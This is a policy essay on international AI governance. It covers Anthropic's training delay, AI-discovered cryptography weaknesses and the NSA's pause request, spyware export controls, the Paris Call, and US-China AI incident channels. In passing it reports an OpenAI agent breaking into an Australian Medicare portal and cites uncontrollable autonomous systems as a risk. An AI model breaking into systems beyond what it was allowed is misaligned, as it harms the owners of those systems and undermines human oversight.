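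Governments may also respond to a pause by one company. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that such a pause has value as a signal, which people who dismiss it overlook. After Anthropic withheld Mythos, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute. The model's hacking ability might have alarmed officials anyway, but a company makes its warning more believable by giving up sales.

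Trying a measure also shows whether it is practical. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful partly as practice. If Anthropic can separate safety research from capabilities research for two weeks at a time, other companies will find it harder to call a legal requirement impossible. Outsiders would need to see how it distinguished the two, though, because the same experiment can often serve both purposes.

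Nobody outside Anthropic can check the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining begins. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, so the essay presented an earlier decision as news. The disclosure makes the delay more credible, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for later stages of training.

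The case against acting alone is that a less careful developer may take the lead. Another commenter gives an example in which AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if anyone else does. On those numbers, Anthropic should not drop out. A short delay is a different choice, though. Suppose that Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, and that the delay cuts this to 45%. The overall chance of a good outcome is 70% without the delay:

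0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

With the delay, the overall chance stays at 70% if the safety work raises Anthropic's own figure from 80% to about 82%:

0.45 × 82.2% + 0.55 × 60% ≈ 70%

Any larger improvement makes the delay worthwhile. The percentages are guesses, but the calculation shows why someone can reasonably support six weeks of extra safety work and oppose a unilateral halt. The calculation leaves out the possibility that Anthropic's speed pushes everyone else to go faster, which is Mowshowitz's main complaint about the company's strategy.

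So far investors have not punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove that investors like caution.

A delay of a few weeks therefore seems defensible even if rivals don't join it. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

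### The weaknesses in cryptography

Days after the essay, another dispute raised the question of whether a few American laboratories should hold back research that others might soon repeat. Encryption protects bank payments, messages and state secrets with mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve in practice. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet.

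The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and kept the methods secret. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

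The National Security Agency wanted more restraint and had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, leaving any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had also told officials of unexpectedly fast progress, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused. The joint statement announced no pause and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries" (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

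Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, had made a similar argument a day earlier in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so stopping friendly attempts would leave the remaining weaknesses for someone else to find.

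The companies' experience supports Goldwasser. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could do the same. But both are American and have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, so secrecy may still delay those rivals by some months. The NSA's fear of theft is also reasonable, because ideas are easier to steal than model weights. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep the work in a small team, but a weaker reason to stop it.

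Any delay helps only those who use it to replace the vulnerable encryption. A bank in Nairobi can adopt the post-quantum standards without seeing the secret findings, and the NSA publicly urged organisations on 2 December to start immediately. But the bank has to trust an American intelligence agency and two American companies about how urgent the change is. The NSA also collects foreign communications, so other governments may wonder whether it would tell them everything it knows. Even a prompt change cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt once the method becomes known.

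## What international agreements have added so far

Slowing the whole field or closing many of the gaps that national measures leave would probably take an agreement between governments. Governments have already tried one on a similar problem, commercial spyware, software that secretly reads a phone's messages or switches on its microphone. The company that sells the spyware, the government that buys it and the journalist whose phone it infects may be in three different countries.

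### Spyware and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, formed after the Cold War, is a group of dozens of states that restrict exports of arms and of technologies with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they agreed to add spyware to their common list of controlled goods. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government writes its own rules and decides which export licences to grant.

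According to the Atlantic Council, some states never joined and some members enforced the restrictions loosely, so vendors moved when one country tightened its controls. The council's Mythical Beasts project mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls. The Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers once export controls restricted it. Investment also crosses borders, which makes a vendor's real owners hard to trace. Founders and staff often move to new companies after the old ones attract attention.

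Even without enforcement, a common list helps honest exporters know what needs a licence, spares each government from having to write its own definition, and gives governments that want to act a legal basis for doing so. But a vendor needs only one country with lax controls, so a strict member may lose the business without making any journalist safer. The council's findings show where vendors went rather than how many sales the controls prevented, so the arrangement may have kept some buyers out or made spyware more expensive.

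A frontier AI developer would find it harder to relocate than a spyware vendor, because it needs enormous data centres as well as a few dozen skilled people. But its customers can relocate easily, as Chinese companies have done through subsidiaries in Singapore. The council therefore wants governments to track key people as they change companies, and to screen investment in offensive AI abroad.

### The Paris Call and the plans for 2027

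Early AI agreements set out broad principles. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign. Almost any government can support such general principles because they don't require developers to do anything specific.

The agreements and proposals of late 2026 are more specific, but most of them are still plans.

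| Arrangement | Participants | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | National AI institutes | Under way |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Agreed in September, with few public details |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Signed on 9 November, with no deadlines |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if its members agree | British proposal for 2027 |
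| UN framework | All UN members, if they agree | The Secretary-General wants it within a year |

President Macron gathered governments and AI companies on 9 November for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting.

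ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers will tell the public about their models' known risks, build in ways to shut the models down, and let qualified outsiders test them. Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

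The promised shared repository would help a country without its own testers, and clearer liability would help a patient harmed by a chatbot built on a foreign model. But the companies accepted outside testing only "where appropriate", and the signatories set no common limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's statement mentions neither a timetable nor sanctions. OpenAI could again take 29 days to warn Australia about a break-in without clearly violating the text.

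Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, the compact could reach the governments that stayed out of the Paris Call. The plan may delay protection in Britain, however. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill.

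On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global AI framework backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is very little time for a negotiation among nearly 200 countries, but it is longer than the four to eight months by which downloadable models have trailed the best American ones.

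Joint testing has produced the clearest results so far. The national institutes cooperate through an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and the signatories of the Paris Call plan to build on its work. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 together in July without needing a treaty.

The institutes can also cooperate without identical national rules. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. This flexibility makes cooperation easier to start, but a developer can still choose the country with the loosest approach.

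### What Trump and Xi agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any of these, because their companies build most of the strongest models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). In September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

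Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later and agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The White House announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But by mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

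The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

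Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a change, as he had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent described a more specific result, an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans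 must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more military operations, but it has little bearing on fraudsters or hackers.

The incident channel could help more with misuse and accidents. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computer systems during a test, American officials might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A warning from the Chinese government within hours could prevent that and help the hospital close the flaw. This would work only if Chinese officials knew about the break-in and were willing to admit it, and if American officials believed them.

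The talks also depend on the wider US-China relationship. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the two countries hold them within their trade consultations, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge. This gives AI safety the attention of powerful officials, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The governments scheduled another round of AI talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

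### What an agreement needs beyond signatures

An agreement protects people only if participants do something they would not otherwise have done. This requires a shared definition of the risk, a way to verify compliance, consequences for violations and a reason to join. AI agreements have made some progress on defining the risk, but much less on the other three.

GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, sees a rough consensus forming on which models need special scrutiny. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all use a threshold near 10²⁶ training operations. But no Chinese model had passed that threshold by October, so an agreement based on computing power alone would not have covered the Chinese model Kimi K3. GCSP proposes combining the threshold with evidence of what a model can do. This is sensible, but testers would have to agree on the evidence.

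Definitions of an incident differ too. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation, defines an incident in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) as an event with consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal might not qualify, since its direct effects were minor. GCSP's proposed definition would cover the break-in because it includes behaviour outside intended limits. Two governments that promised to report every incident could therefore still disagree about whether to report the break-in.

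The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A testing institute can check a model that a developer hands over, but it can't tell whether the developer has a more dangerous, undisclosed one.

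Verification and penalties work together. Suppose that a developer gains g by breaking a promise, that others detect this with probability q, and that the developer then loses F. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

qF > g

The table uses an invented gain of $20 million, which a company might earn by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Is keeping the promise cheaper? |
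|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| 10% | $100 million | $10 million | No |
| 10% | $300 million | $30 million | Yes |
| 100% | None | None | No |

The Paris Call is closest to the last row, although the real penalty is not quite zero, because a signatory that breaks its word might lose customers or embarrass its executives. That penalty is probably too small to restrain a company that believes it is in a race.

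Penalties also make an agreement less attractive to join. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes combining them with rewards. Laboratories, cloud companies and governments would file plans for responding to AI accidents in a public registry, stating what would make them act and what they would do. Good plans could earn a company public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to carry out their plans.

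A national authority could run such a registry for its own companies. For countries, the strongest reason to join an international one is usually access to a large market or a scarce technology. The United States could offer China more chips in return for verified safeguards, or threaten to withhold chips without them. The two sides kept chip controls out of the September talks, which left the incident channel without this incentive. That may have been right at first, since a dispute over chips could have prevented any agreement.

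### How much a small group can do

Some supporters of cooperation don't want to wait for every country to join. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for several overlapping coalitions that grow outward from a core, rather than one central body for AI. They think allies can cooperate most deeply, while wider groups have less common ground. If a small group controls a chokepoint, it may be able to achieve much of what is needed without universal membership.

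Small groups are also easier to hold together. Suppose an agreement fails if any member leaves, and each member has an independent 95% chance of staying. An agreement among four members then has an 81% chance of surviving, and one among 40 has a 13% chance. Real governments influence one another, so these figures illustrate the tendency and are not forecasts.

Chips suit this approach best because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States can tighten the rules on renting chips abroad, as it did in November, but it depends on the Netherlands, home of ASML, for the most advanced chipmaking machines. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Dutch foreign minister, visiting Beijing, called export controls a decision for his own country and opposed a US bill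 to tighten restrictions on selling such equipment to China. The group badly needs the Netherlands, though not Brazil or Kenya, so a small membership gives each member more power to block the rest.

The security of model weights is a harder case. A handful of governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the laboratories whose models are worth stealing, so a security agreement would gain little from including every country. Allies could agree on a minimum standard and help one another meet it. Including China would protect more laboratories, but inspectors who checked a laboratory's security would learn a lot about how to break into it, so neither the United States nor China is likely to admit the other's inspectors. They could more easily promise to warn each other when criminals steal a dangerous model.

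Incident alerts need the fewest participants to start. A few companies run the most capable agents, and each one that reports its accidents adds some protection even if the others do not. But the people who need the warning can be in any country. Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach through a channel between Washington and Beijing. The Paris Call would suit that case better because OpenAI signed it, provided that its alerts also reach countries that have not signed.

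Existing rules for epidemics and nuclear accidents suggest how to run such a system. Mengesha points out that the International Health Regulations require states to pass on warnings by set deadlines, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard categories for accidents, so officials can act on an alert without first debating what it means. Even a crude common scale would help with AI incidents, although they are harder to classify because a single one may start as a software fault and end as a biological danger.

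### Whether exclusion speeds up rivals

The main objection to small groups is that the excluded countries build their own supply. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* argues that technology controls have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the technological advantage of the countries that impose them. Trump conceded part of this in November, when he said that he would accept selling China only older chips, or none, but that China would then make its own.

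Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States lets them buy under licence, because China was building its own chip industry. He also thought that industry was probably many years behind. Both can be true, because Chinese companies may avoid even the American chips they can get, for fear of losing access later, while Chinese chips remain too scarce or too weak to replace the best American ones.

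Exclusion therefore seems to gain the group time now but reduce its influence later, because the group will eventually face a supplier that it cannot control and that has little reason to cooperate. Incident alerts largely avoid this problem, since a country can share a warning without giving up any chips.

### What rivals can still agree on

Chinese institutions have also proposed forms of cooperation. *Advancing a Global Framework* supports a system centred on the United Nations, and China's government has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A UN-centred system would give countries without frontier developers a voice, which a club of chip suppliers does not. It would also give China more influence than such a club does, so China's proposal serves its interests as well as its stated concern for safety.

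The World Internet Conference's 2026 report makes more practical recommendations: comparable safety tests, joint checks on whether developers keep their commitments, shared incident reports, better arrangements for agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Tencent, as well as researchers in Britain and France. Their participation shows that people in China and Europe can describe the problem in similar terms, though it does not commit the companies to anything.

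GCSP's article argues that rivals can agree on a short list of extreme risks even while they fight over chips. The risks are attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The article compares AI with civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with narrow, practical measures and built wider systems later.

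Agreement looks more promising on some of the four risks than on others. An epidemic would endanger both countries, but states also carry out cyberattacks and manipulation, and a government may want to restrict criminals' tools while keeping its own. Online fraud is less dramatic than any of the four, but Xi said in Shenzhen that Chinese and American cooperation against it had already produced good results. Police can work together on fraud without the two countries agreeing on who should lead in AI.

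Shared fear may still not be enough to make governments cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know how much money was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Governments know even less about how capable a model must be before it makes an epidemic much more likely. Better joint tests could therefore make later agreements easier to reach, as well as warn defenders.

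Testing before release may be the most useful next subject for US-China talks on AI. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Under the US framework of June, developers can already voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and the Shanghai AI Lab has a framework that requires tests for extreme risks. Using agreed methods, each government could test whether its own companies' models provide help with pathogens, then tell the other whether a model passed, without handing over weights. But each would have to trust the other's results, and a country that suspected cheating could check only the models the other had already released.
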